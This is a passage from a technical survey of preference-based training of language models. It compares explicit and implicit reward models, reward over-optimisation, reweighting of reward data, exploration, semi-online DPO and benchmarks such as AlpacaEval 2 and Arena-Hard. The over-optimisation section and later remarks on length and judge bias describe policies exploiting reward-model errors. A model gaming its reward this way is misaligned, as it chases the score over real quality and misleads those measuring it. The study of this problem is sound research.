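Neither offline version measures how long the new policy's summaries are. The company has to sample summaries after training, count their words and build more pairs if too many exceed the limit. A PPO run produces this count with every batch.

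### Explicit and implicit rewards

Relabelling requires something that can rank responses. A policy trained with DPO can do this itself, because its implicit reward gives any response a score. The alternative is an explicit reward model, the separate network that PPO uses. The two differ only in how they compute the score. The implicit reward is the scaled log-ratio from the DPO loss, whereas an explicit reward model computes

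$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle,$$

where $h_{x,y}$ is the network's internal representation of the prompt and the whole response, and $u$ is a vector of trained weights. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared explicit and implicit reward models at 2 and 7 billion parameters. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments on test data similar to the training data, and in over 90% of those on data from other sources. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

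They also used each kind of reward model to label fresh responses between rounds of DPO. Two rounds raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced the gap between implicit and explicit reward models to the implicit models' greater sensitivity to wording. Raising the explicit reward of one response during training also tends to raise the rewards of responses with similar internal representations, even if they share no words. An implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, and making one token more probable leaves less probability for others that could fill the same place. Raising the reward of one phrase can therefore lower the reward of a synonym.

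In a small experiment, the team trained both explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both kinds ranked these phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

Another possible explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task than an explicit one because it must also learn to write good responses. The team tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, even though they could not write a single valid route.

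With six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and realistic data, the average accuracies were:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
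| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models are therefore better on only some kinds of unfamiliar data. They handle new wording better, but after training on chat, implicit reward models ranked answers in mathematics and code more accurately. The two papers' results also differ on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found no overall gap between the two types of model.

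Explicit models may also have an advantage when labels are noisy. In an experiment with randomised labels, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that the implicit reward fitted the labels almost perfectly, while the explicit model hardly fitted them at all.

These results matter most when developers use a DPO policy to score responses. They are weaker evidence of how well the policy writes, because Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the policy's win rate.

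### Over-optimisation

The reward model can score anything the policy writes, but it overrates some responses. PPO makes high-scoring responses more common, including the overrated ones. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller "proxy" reward models. They then ran PPO against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence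 from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance. If the formula holds that far, a policy loses its entire gain when its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak.

Larger proxy reward models and more preference labels gave higher gold scores, but training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely improved a reward model beyond chance. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much as ending the run early would. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their PPO settings.

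### Reweighting the reward model's data

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because its training pairs usually come from the starting policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to retrain it during the run on the same labelled pairs, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, the weight of a pair is

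$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Multiplying each pair's Bradley-Terry loss by this weight gives, on average, the loss that new labelled pairs from the current policy would have given. The method needs no new responses or labels, but it does need the starting policy's probabilities for the old responses. In the experiments, the team ran PPO for 100,000 samples, retrained the reward model and repeated the cycle. Each time, they reset the value model and made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the reward model should now be accurate on that policy's responses.

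The figures below are win rates against the reference responses in each dataset, as judged by a larger reward model. The last column uses three rounds of training:

| Task and model | DPO | PPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (with GRPO, not PPO) | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
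| Short chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Short chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement over ordinary PPO or GRPO is 9 points or more on summaries but only about 3 on chat. Every row except the first comes from a single run.

The reweighting probably contributed little. Raw weights vary enormously for whole responses, so the method raises them to the power of 0.001. A pair that has become 485 million times as likely under the current policy then counts only 1.02 times as much as before. In an ablation on summaries, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. About two-thirds of the three-round gain came from the new KL reference. Retraining may also have helped by producing a reward model with different errors from those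 the policy had learned to exploit. The ablation did not test this by retraining with equal weights.

The case for true reweighting rests more on theory and a toy problem, in which unflattened weights made the reward model more accurate near the current policy. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so without flattening, the bound is almost uninformative for long texts.

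Another approach updates the reward model on the policy's new responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that predicts the average score for each prompt. Responses scoring well above the prediction become positive examples, and those scoring well below it become negative ones. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a policy trained with it improved from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2. However, the reward model supplies its own labels, so if it confidently overrates a response, the update treats that response as good and reinforces the error.

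New labels from an independent judge avoid this problem, and they help more when they cover the policy's own responses. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), GPT-4.1 labelled pairs of responses from either the starting policy or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GRPO reached a win rate of 26.8% with a reward model trained on the policy's responses and 22.4% with one trained on Gemini's.

### Does a better reward model give a better policy?

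Developers can use RewardBench 2 to help choose between reward models. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several responses and the reward model selects one. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the selected responses well, with a correlation of 0.87.

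Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a supervised Tülu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Weak reward models produced worse policies, but the benefit of a better reward model soon levelled off. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, about as good as the DPO policy trained on the same preference data, which scored 60.3. The best PPO policy beat DPO, but they picked the best checkpoint across several settings, which somewhat favours PPO.

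Some reward models with high benchmark scores did much worse in PPO. They had started from a different model family branch than the policy, or their training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. The team therefore advises developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own model, which takes more work than swapping in the reward model itself. The team also left out reward models whose tokenizers differed from the policy's, because these are complicated to use in PPO.

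Best-of-N is probably easier to predict because it stays close to the starting policy. With 16 responses, as in this test, the KL divergence from that policy is at most $\log 16-15/16$, or about 1.8, whereas PPO runs on Reddit summaries have reached 27 to 29. A reward model can be accurate near the starting policy and fail farther from it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared three reward models that performed similarly in best-of-N sampling. When they were used for PPO, quality soon fell with two of them.

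In other experiments too, a reward model's overall accuracy was a weak guide to the policy's performance. Ivison and colleagues raised a reward model's score on the original RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8 by training it on more data, but the PPO policy's average score fell from 62.2 to 61.6. A larger reward model raised the policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but its overall average by only 0.6 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a clearer benefit from size. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy's answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable and gave better results on Arena-Hard.

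Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and found correlations below 0.4 between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement, some of them negative. They argue that some errors do no harm. Overrating a response that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, because if a common response earns 0.8 and a rare one earns 1, the policy may settle on the common one for a long time. Their adjusted measure of accuracy ignores errors that are unlikely to attract the policy. It usually predicted results better, but the correlations were still weak.

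How well a reward model's benchmark score predicts policy quality also depends on the benchmark. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO with 17 reward models and found that scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while scores on its own benchmark of cultural knowledge explained over 60%.

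### When a reward model labels the offline pairs

A defender of PPO might object that offline training has the same weakness, because a reward model often labels the preference pairs. ArmoRM labelled them in the main test of constrained preference optimisation, and quality-estimation models labelled them in contrastive preference optimisation. If such a model scores summaries higher for being long, its labels will have the same bias, and the policy will learn to write long summaries.

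Reward model errors affect both methods, but in different ways. In offline training, the reward model ranks a fixed set of responses once, so an error matters only if it changes a label in that set. Developers can inspect those labels before training. Under PPO, the policy keeps generating new responses, so an error that affects none of the stored pairs can become the main influence on training. However, PPO also benefits when the reward model scores new responses correctly.

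Offline training can over-optimise even without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* reported a slight decline in performance late in training, but left open whether this was over-optimisation. To investigate, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two other offline losses, SLiC and IPO, at seven values of $\beta$. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With a small $\beta$, which permits more drift, many runs performed best after only a quarter of the data. Over-optimisation was worst in the smallest model, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

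The formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the fit is weak evidence that the cause is the same. The two sets of curves also don't show which approach loses more quality for the same drift, since one measures gold scores and the other win rates. Ackermann and colleagues offer a more direct comparison on summaries. DPO got worse when they trained it for more than 100,000 samples, so they stopped it there, while their PPO runs continued to 300,000.

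## Exploration and the source of training responses

Exploration means finding responses that are better than those in the data. PPO explores by sampling responses from the policy. If a sampled response is unusually good and the reward model scores it highly, the update makes such responses more likely. An offline loss can make new responses more likely only as a side effect of training on those in the dataset. However, sampling can produce only responses to which the policy already gives some probability.

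### The odds of finding a rare response

Suppose the policy answers a question well 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of $n$ samples is good is $1-0.99^n$, which is 7.7% for 8 samples and 47.4% for 64. If the policy answers well only 0.01% of the time, the chance that 64 samples include a good response is 0.6%.

A graded reward makes the search easier because small improvements also raise it. Suppose the reward rises as summaries get shorter, and the policy's summaries average 200 words with a standard deviation of 30. A 50-word summary would appear about once in 3.5 million samples, but the shortest of eight samples would average about 157 words. If each round of training moved the policy's average to that of the shortest of eight and kept the same spread, the shortest summaries in the next three rounds would average about 115, 72 and 29 words. Four rounds would therefore be enough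 to reach 50 words, and each would need only responses close to what the policy was already writing.

A right-or-wrong reward gives no such guidance before the first correct answer.

Sampling more responses per problem finds more of the rare answers, but the benefit can level off quickly. Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Accuracy was 55.7% with four responses per problem in training, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

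### Where the good responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh samples matter most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. They tested this with artificial rewards for response length. One favoured the shortest responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and another favoured responses close to the average length in the data, which the model often wrote.

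The team trained with PPO and varied how many responses the policy generated at a time, always using 64 per update. With 64 generated at a time, every update used fresh responses. With 256, the last of four updates used responses that were three updates old. Fresher responses clearly sped up learning when the reward favoured short responses, but made little difference when it favoured ones of average length. The same pattern appeared with two simpler on-policy methods, apart from some instability.

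Length is an easy target because a policy can approach it in small steps. The team therefore also trained Pythia-1.4B on a general instruction-following task, using a learned model of human preferences as the true reward. Training on more recently sampled responses led to higher rewards on this task too.

Reusing responses did less harm than using stale ones. In the short-response task, PPO did about as well with eight updates on each sample as with one, probably because of its clipping. A method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two updates per sample but got worse with many, since imitating old samples pulls the policy back towards the copy that generated them. Reuse may be more harmful to PPO on harder tasks, as Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes destabilised their much larger runs.

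### Why fresh samples help without new labels

In many comparisons, the reward model used for on-policy RL was trained on the same preference pairs as the offline method. Sampling from the policy adds no human judgements, so it is not obvious why it should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that sampling from the policy does not help under ideal conditions.

A policy's log-probabilities can serve as rewards. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, the reward that best fits the preference pairs is the one defined by the policy that offline training would find. Reinforcement learning on that reward then produces the same policy. This result assumes perfect optimisation but does not depend on how well the data cover the possible responses. With a reference model, it also requires the policy to be flexible enough to reach the unrestricted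 optimum.

The paper's experiments found a clear gap all the same. The team trained Pythia models on TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation dataset, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. For the version with fresh responses, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. The win rates are averages over three runs:

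| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on the supervised model's own summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| DPO on the original pairs, then on the resulting model's own summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper calls the last two methods online DPO. However, the model apparently generated all the summaries before each run, so both methods are closer to single rounds of semi-online training. The gain therefore did not require new responses at every step.

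The team's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from a limited number of pairs, such as checking whether a summary mentions the writer's main problem. Reinforcement learning searches only among policies that are optimal for such rules. Offline training searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs in more complicated ways, so it needs more data to find a good one.

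Two kinds of evidence support this. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 6.9 billion at choosing among a 6.9B policy's summaries, which suggests that judging them is a fairly simple task. The team also predicted that the gain would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. On two-word summaries, training on the model's own responses raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, where the reward was word overlap with a human summary that the model never saw, the same training lowered the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass over the original data raised it to 0.358.

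The results of both tests have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so the stored pairs cover a larger share of them, and the coverage theorem would also predict a smaller gap. In the overlap test, the reward model had to predict similarity to an unseen text and may have been too inaccurate to help.

The paper also tries to rule out rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised win rates by only about half a point, which counts against the idea that extra samples help mainly by making optimisation easier. Its case against better control of drift as an explanation is weaker. Both methods used the same penalty for leaving the reference model, as the paper points out, but the DPO loss limits drift only through the responses it trains on, and the two methods trained on different responses. The paper accepts that coverage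 contributes to the gap.

The source of the responses may explain much of the advantage. In a further experiment, the supervised 1.4B model wrote all the original pairs and GPT-4o labelled them. Ordinary DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%, compared with 58.8% when the reward model chose the pairs, so the advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. However, GPT-4o also judged the results, which may have favoured ordinary DPO.

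There is also some direct evidence against the preferred explanation. The explicit reward model predicted held-out labels better than DPO's implicit reward, as the explanation requires, but removing the reference model from the implicit reward eliminated most of that difference. The Hamiltonian cycle experiment described earlier also counts against the explanation, because implicit reward models learned to recognise valid routes almost perfectly without being able to write one. The explanation remains plausible for summarisation with small models, but the evidence that it is the main cause is not strong.

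### Rewarding unfamiliar responses

Ordinary sampling explores only by chance. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a bonus for responses that have seldom appeared before. Their method, count-based online preference optimisation (COPO), is unrelated to either CPO. It maximises

$$-\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,y)+\lambda}}\right],$$

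where $N(x,y)$ is the number of times a response to the prompt has appeared, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A response seen once earns a bonus of about 1 before multiplication by $\alpha$, while one seen 100 times earns about 0.1.

Long responses almost never repeat word for word, so counting exact repeats would be useless. COPO instead estimates a count by giving each response a random label of +1 or −1 every time it appears. After $m$ appearances, the expected square of the average label is $1/m$. A small network learns to predict the labels from the language model's internal representation of the response. Its best prediction is the average label, so the squared prediction estimates $1/m$. Responses with similar representations get similar predictions, so they share counts. To reduce noise, the network predicts 20 random labels at once.

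Training runs in three rounds, each on a different part of the dataset. The policy generates one response to every prompt, and a small ranking model compares it with the two stored responses. The best and worst of the three form the new pair. The sampling temperature is 0, so the policy always outputs the most likely next token. New responses therefore appear only when training has changed the policy, which makes the bonus more important than under random sampling.

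The method helped most when data were scarce. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training with 20% of the preference data. The model's win rate before this training was 22.92. SELM, another exploration method, favours responses that might earn a high reward but does not keep count of earlier responses.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
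|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 26.60 | 28.01 | 28.16 |
| SELM | 27.81 | 28.79 | 29.25 |
| COPO | 28.32 | 30.14 | 31.80 |

Online DPO hardly improved after the second round, while COPO kept improving. COPO's final lead of 3.6 points is a little over twice the standard error of a single score, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. With all the data, the lead was 2.4 points.

Changing the ranking model made a bigger difference. Replacing the original 0.4-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised COPO's score from 35.54 to 41.78. Bai and colleagues suggest that wider exploration needs a more accurate reward model.

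Novel responses are also not always better. In the last round with another model, Zephyr-7B, responses became longer and the length-controlled win rate fell slightly, from 27.21 to 26.91. The team suspects that the bonus rewarded longer text because it was unlike earlier responses. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that rewards are a linear function of known features, so it does not show how well the method works in practice.

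### Semi-online training

Semi-online training explores with responses from a recent copy of the policy. In the set-up used by Lanchantin and colleagues, each cycle has five steps:

1. The software copies the policy's current parameters to a separate generator.
2. The generator writes several responses to each prompt needed for the next $s$ updates.
3. A reward model or an answer checker scores the responses.
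4. The software forms one preference pair per prompt. With a reward model, it takes the highest and lowest scorers. With a checker, it takes a random correct response and a random incorrect one, and skips the prompt if all the responses are correct or all are wrong.
5. The policy makes $s$ updates with the DPO loss, and the cycle starts again.

With 64 prompts per update and $s=100$, the generator can generate responses to 6,400 prompts in parallel without waiting for the policy to change. The responses are up to 99 updates old when the policy trains on them, compared with at most nine when $s=10$.

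Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics and on user requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The starting model wrote all the responses for the offline runs, so offline DPO also trained on the model's own text. The first two columns of results show accuracy on mathematics problems, and the other two show scores for the models trained on user requests, with GPT-4o as judge.

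| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
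| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, refreshing the responses every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing them at every update. On user requests, training with $s=10$ scored 7 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but less than 1 point below with an older GPT-4 judge. The team found $s=100$ too unstable on user requests. They used only 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so 100 updates meant more than three passes over the same responses.

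The results for user requests are better evidence that fresh responses help than the mathematics results. In the mathematics runs, the team also updated the reference model in semi-online and online training but kept it fixed in offline training, which may have produced part of the gain, as it did in the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. For user requests, the reference model stayed fixed in every run, and online DPO still beat offline DPO by 23 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. Some of that lead may reflect a bias towards longer responses in the reward model, since responses generally grew longer during semi-online and online training. The team chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward to limit this effect.

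The choice of loss mattered much less than how recently the model had generated the responses. Online DPO and GRPO had similar results overall, and combining their losses made no substantial difference. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, instead of choosing one of each, made no substantial difference either.

Online training also had problems. In mathematics, the starting model's shorter answers were more often correct than its longer ones, and online DPO with a fixed reference model sometimes exaggerated this pattern until the responses were too short to be useful. Updating the reference model prevented this.

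A more general problem is that training on mathematics made the policy less varied. The entropy of its next-token predictions, or how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell substantially under both GRPO and DPO with fresh responses. Adding a term to keep entropy high did not reliably solve this. Lower entropy can undermine exploration. For example, if the probability of a rare good response falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one in 64 samples drops from 47.4% to 6.2%. Entropy may have fallen in offline DPO too, but the team measured it only on the training responses, and in offline DPO the current policy had not written them.

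### When a model's own responses are not good enough

Lanchantin and colleagues started from a capable chat model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that weaker models can learn more from stored responses. They trained each model for two rounds with DPO, using either stored responses from the UltraFeedback dataset or the model's own responses from the start of the round. The same small ranking model labelled all the pairs. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

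| Training responses | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Stored | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Stored, then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then stored | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

Llama-3 learned more from its own responses than from stored ones in both rounds. Zephyr learned more from stored responses at first, but after one round on them, its own responses became much more useful. Phi-2 scored lower after training on its own responses, both at the start and after a round on stored ones. These drops of 1.1 to 1.6 points are only about one to two standard errors, so they are weak evidence that training on its own responses can make a model worse. Zephyr's results are much stronger evidence that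 a model's own responses can be a poor choice early on.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality examples to refine what it can already do. To separate the effect of quality from the effect of who wrote the responses, they trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the stored ones. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised Zephyr's score only to 13.53, about the same as its own responses did. After a first round on stored responses, the Llama-3 pairs raised the score to 29.32, which was higher than a second round on stored responses achieved but lower than a round on Zephyr's own responses did.

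The team also proposes a simple test for choosing the training data. For each prompt, the ranking model compares two of the policy's own responses with two stored ones. If the policy's responses win more than half of the comparisons, developers should train on them; otherwise, they should train on the stored ones. The policy's responses won 62% of comparisons for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the first-round results. After Zephyr trained for a round on stored responses, its win rate rose to 66%, and its own responses were the better choice for further training. The test failed once, after Zephyr had instead trained for a round on its own responses. Its win rate was 58%, but stored responses still helped more.

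These results seem to conflict with those of Tajwar and colleagues, who found fresh samples most useful when good responses were rare. Weak models rarely write good responses, so they should gain the most. The difference may lie in how often new responses were sampled. Tajwar and colleagues refreshed the responses every few updates and used a reward that rose with small improvements, so their policies could move gradually towards the best responses. Sun and colleagues refreshed them only once per round. If both responses in a pair are poor, the model learns little from preferring the better one, and no new responses are sampled until the next round.

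### Fresh pairs in the two CPO losses

Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested a CPO loss, but their experiments suggest what would happen if developers used one to train a model on fresh pairs.

In contrastive preference optimisation, the likelihood term would play a different role. Offline, it teaches the policy to imitate preferred text that may be better than anything the policy usually writes. With fresh pairs, the preferred text comes from the policy itself. Averaged over a policy's own responses, the gradient of their log-probability is zero:

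$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

Suppose the current policy has just written both responses in a pair. Their two gradients then cancel on average, and it follows that

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

On average, the likelihood term therefore acts like a second, half-strength contrast between the two responses, so it adds nothing that the preference term could not provide.

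This fits what Lanchantin and colleagues found when they added a likelihood term to online and semi-online DPO for mathematics. The term did not help, and the preferred responses had not been losing much probability without it. Averaging the term over tokens seemed to favour shorter responses, which is a reason for caution because the most common implementation of contrastive preference optimisation probably averages it this way.

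Of the methods Sun and colleagues tested, SLiC-HF is the closest to contrastive preference optimisation, as it also contrasts two responses without a reference model. Its results mostly followed the same pattern as DPO's, but Llama-3's score fell from 28.88 after a round on stored responses to 12.66 after a further round on its own responses. With DPO, the same sequence had improved the score to 40.57. This is only one result, and its cause is unclear, but it is a reason to watch for a similar collapse when using contrastive preference optimisation in this way.

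In constrained preference optimisation, the effect of the margin would depend on the reference model. If developers use a constant margin and reset the reference model to the current policy before every step, every pair has the same weight in the gradient. A margin of 1 then only makes every gradient 46% larger than it would be without a margin, and Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels this increase because it rescales gradients by their typical size. A margin can have a lasting effect only if the reference model stays fixed for longer.

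The method gave its best results when the reference model was damaged. Fresh pairs look least promising in those cases, because the model may well write worse responses than the stored ones, as Zephyr did at first. It would make sense to train on stored pairs first and switch to fresh ones once the model's own responses are about as good as the stored ones.

### An offline stage before reinforcement learning

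Some developers already train in this order. The *Tülu 3* recipe runs DPO on a fixed dataset before a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The offline stage takes less compute than the reinforcement learning stage, and it can make good responses common enough to appear in the policy's samples.

The experiments suggest that an initial offline stage is worthwhile only for some models. Sun and colleagues report that Zephyr scored 33.28 when it trained on stored responses first and 19.16 when it trained on its own responses in both rounds. Llama-3 did worse when it started with stored responses, scoring 40.57 compared with 44.52. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the 1.4B model did better with an offline stage, although it also trained for longer. The 2.8B model did slightly better without one.

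The order of later stages matters too, as Lanchantin and colleagues found when they ran online DPO on two kinds of task. The last two columns show MATH500 accuracy and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | – | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| User requests | – | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Mathematics | User requests | 33.3 | 78.8 |
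| User requests | Mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | – | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on mathematics and then on user requests left the model's accuracy in mathematics below its starting value of 47.4%. Training on user requests first kept most of the possible gain in mathematics and also improved the model on user requests. The team suggests that AlpacaEval 2 contains some mathematics and coding questions, which would explain why finishing with mathematics helped on that benchmark.

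## Results on dialogue, summarisation and code

PPO beat offline DPO on both dialogue and code in the best-known comparisons from 2024. Its lead was large in some experiments and under one point in others. Comparisons from 2025 found no consistent winner. The results depend heavily on what the researchers held fixed and how they measured quality.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same base model and use the same preference data. PPO's reward model should learn only from that data, because extra labels would give PPO information that DPO lacks. Both methods should also get the same tuning effort and, ideally, the same compute.

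Equal compute is the hardest condition to meet. As Ivison and colleagues point out, DPO needs neither a reward model nor new responses during training, so a developer with a fixed budget can usually try more settings with DPO than with PPO.

Tuning effort matters even among offline methods. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used about 86,000 GPU hours to train Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO under many settings. With the best settings for each method, the average reward scores were all about 1.6 and within 0.05 points of each other. The best DPO model's answers beat the best SimPO model's 47.5% of the time, but this fell to 44.3% when the team compared each method's 75th-percentile run.

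Picking the best run also favours methods with more settings to search. This study tested 24 combinations of SimPO's own two settings and five values of $\beta$ for DPO. PPO has more settings than either, so a long search can improve its results considerably, and a short one can make it look much worse than it is.

### How AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard work

AlpacaEval 2 contains 805 user requests. For each request, a judge, normally GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the tested model's answer being better, so 50% means parity with GPT-4 Turbo.

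Judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers. The length-controlled win rate corrects for this using a logistic regression fitted to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the model's quality, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request. It is the win rate the regression gives when the length term is set to zero. If the quality term is −0.5, the length term is +0.6 and the difficulty term is zero, the raw win rate is $\sigma(0.1)$, or 52%, and the length-controlled rate is $\sigma(-0.5)$, or 38%.

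Correcting win rates for length can change which method looks better. In the main test of constrained preference optimisation, DPO had a higher raw win rate than SimPO but a lower length-controlled win rate. The correction can also be too large if the longer answers were more useful.

Arena-Hard has 500 harder requests, many of them technical, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. The judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4 and rates how large the difference is. It does this in both orders to limit the effect of any preference for the first answer. The original scoring does not correct for length.

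Neither benchmark corrects for a judge's other biases, such as favouring lists or a confident tone. These biases are especially a problem when the same family of models labelled the training data, because the policy may have learned to match them. Changing the judge can also shift scores considerably.

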